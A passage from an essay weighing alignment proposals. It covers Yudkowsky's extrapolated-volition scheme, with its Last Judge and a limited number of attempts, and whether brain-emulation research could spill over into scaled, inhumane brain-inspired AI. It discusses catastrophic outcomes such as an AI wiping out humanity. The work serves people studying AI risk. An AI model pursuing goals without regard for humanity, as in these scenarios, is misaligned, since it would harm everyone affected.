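The AI would do something similar for everyone on Earth, on much harder questions. It would model each person's mind and predict what that person would want after learning more, thinking for longer, becoming more like the person they wished to be, and growing up further alongside other people. The AI would act where these predicted wishes strongly agreed, and leave options open where they didn't. Yudkowsky wants the AI to require much less agreement to prevent something than to impose something.

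He doesn't expect this procedure to run the world forever. It would first find out what people would want to replace it with. He thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He tests the idea by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them to include the whole world, not only people who shared their beliefs, so he has to follow the same advice himself.

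This answers several objections to the first batch. A farmer in Bangladesh would count as much as a programmer, and nobody would have to stay uncorrupted for a century. Yudkowsky does consider letting one carefully chosen person, the Last Judge, see the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but not change it. That is far less power than the proposal gives the first batch, though a bad judge could still approve a terrible outcome.

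But Yudkowsky worries that the predictions themselves might be terrible. Perhaps only 20% of people would care about kindness after reflection, and the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, or might exclude the kind minority from future decisions. He wouldn't rig the procedure to prevent this, because he regards that as taking over the world, but the programmers could refuse to switch it on and try a different one. He would allow them about three attempts. People with a high L may find that too little protection.

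Wyeth's objection to "human values" applies here too, since the outcome could depend on how the programmers combined everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices might have a huge effect, but he hopes the procedure would correct poor choices when it redesigned itself.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody can build this AI without first solving alignment, and supporters of emulation doubt that anyone can do so in time. Yudkowsky says that choosing a good goal is easier than building a system that can pursue one without wiping out humanity. The two plans could be combined if a few emulations worked on the technical problem and an institution checked their results before anyone switched the AI on. The emulations' views about how people should live would then matter much less, but the emulations would still have to be honest about what they had built.

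### Whether emulation research makes AI more dangerous

Every plan that uses emulations, including the modest ones, risks giving AI companies knowledge they could use, because researchers would learn how parts of the brain work long before they could copy a whole person. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation in 2014 that work on emulation would probably spill over into brain-inspired AI before it produced even a distorted copy of a human mind.

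A critic of emulation research developed the argument in 2026. If a project had a good emulation of a mouse, somebody else could take the emulated cortex, enlarge it enormously and train it to do useful work. The result might be very intelligent, but it would have no particular reason to be humane. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data would make this worse, because it is easier to make a system work than to make it work like a person. The critic also doubts that one secret project could do all the research without leaks.

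The expected harm from partial results could outweigh the expected benefit of complete success. Suppose that a project has a 10% chance of producing a human emulation in time, and that success would raise the chance of a good future by 20 percentage points. Otherwise, the project produces partial results, which lower that chance by three points. On average, the project lowers the chance of a good future by 0.7 points. These numbers are invented, and if partial results lowered the chance by only two points, the project would raise it by 0.2 points on average.

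One commenter replied that AI companies are making rapid progress anyway, so a few ideas from neuroscience would hardly matter. This is plausible during an AI race but less convincing during a halt, when an emulation project might be doing research for AI companies that they couldn't openly do themselves.

Another commenter mostly agreed with the critic but defended brain mapping, which records how neurons connect without trying to build a working mind. The commenter thought most of the danger comes from understanding how the cortex learns. A wiring map would add little to that understanding, because it is a snapshot and scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. It could be much more useful for studying the innate drives behind feelings such as loneliness and compassion. These drives seem to depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, and researchers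 characterise only about ten groups a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, but a map could show researchers which groups to study first, and their findings might help people build a kinder AI.

The critic still thought that publishing a map would probably make partial emulations easier to build. The two agreed that a project to emulate whole humans would be dangerous, so the defence of brain mapping doesn't apply to the proposal. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes more sense when people are unlikely to work out how to control AI by themselves, when brain-inspired AI and a second transition from emulations to AI are lesser worries, and when emulation and AI would arrive at about the same time anyway. If the 2026 memo is right, the last condition holds only if somebody slows AI down.
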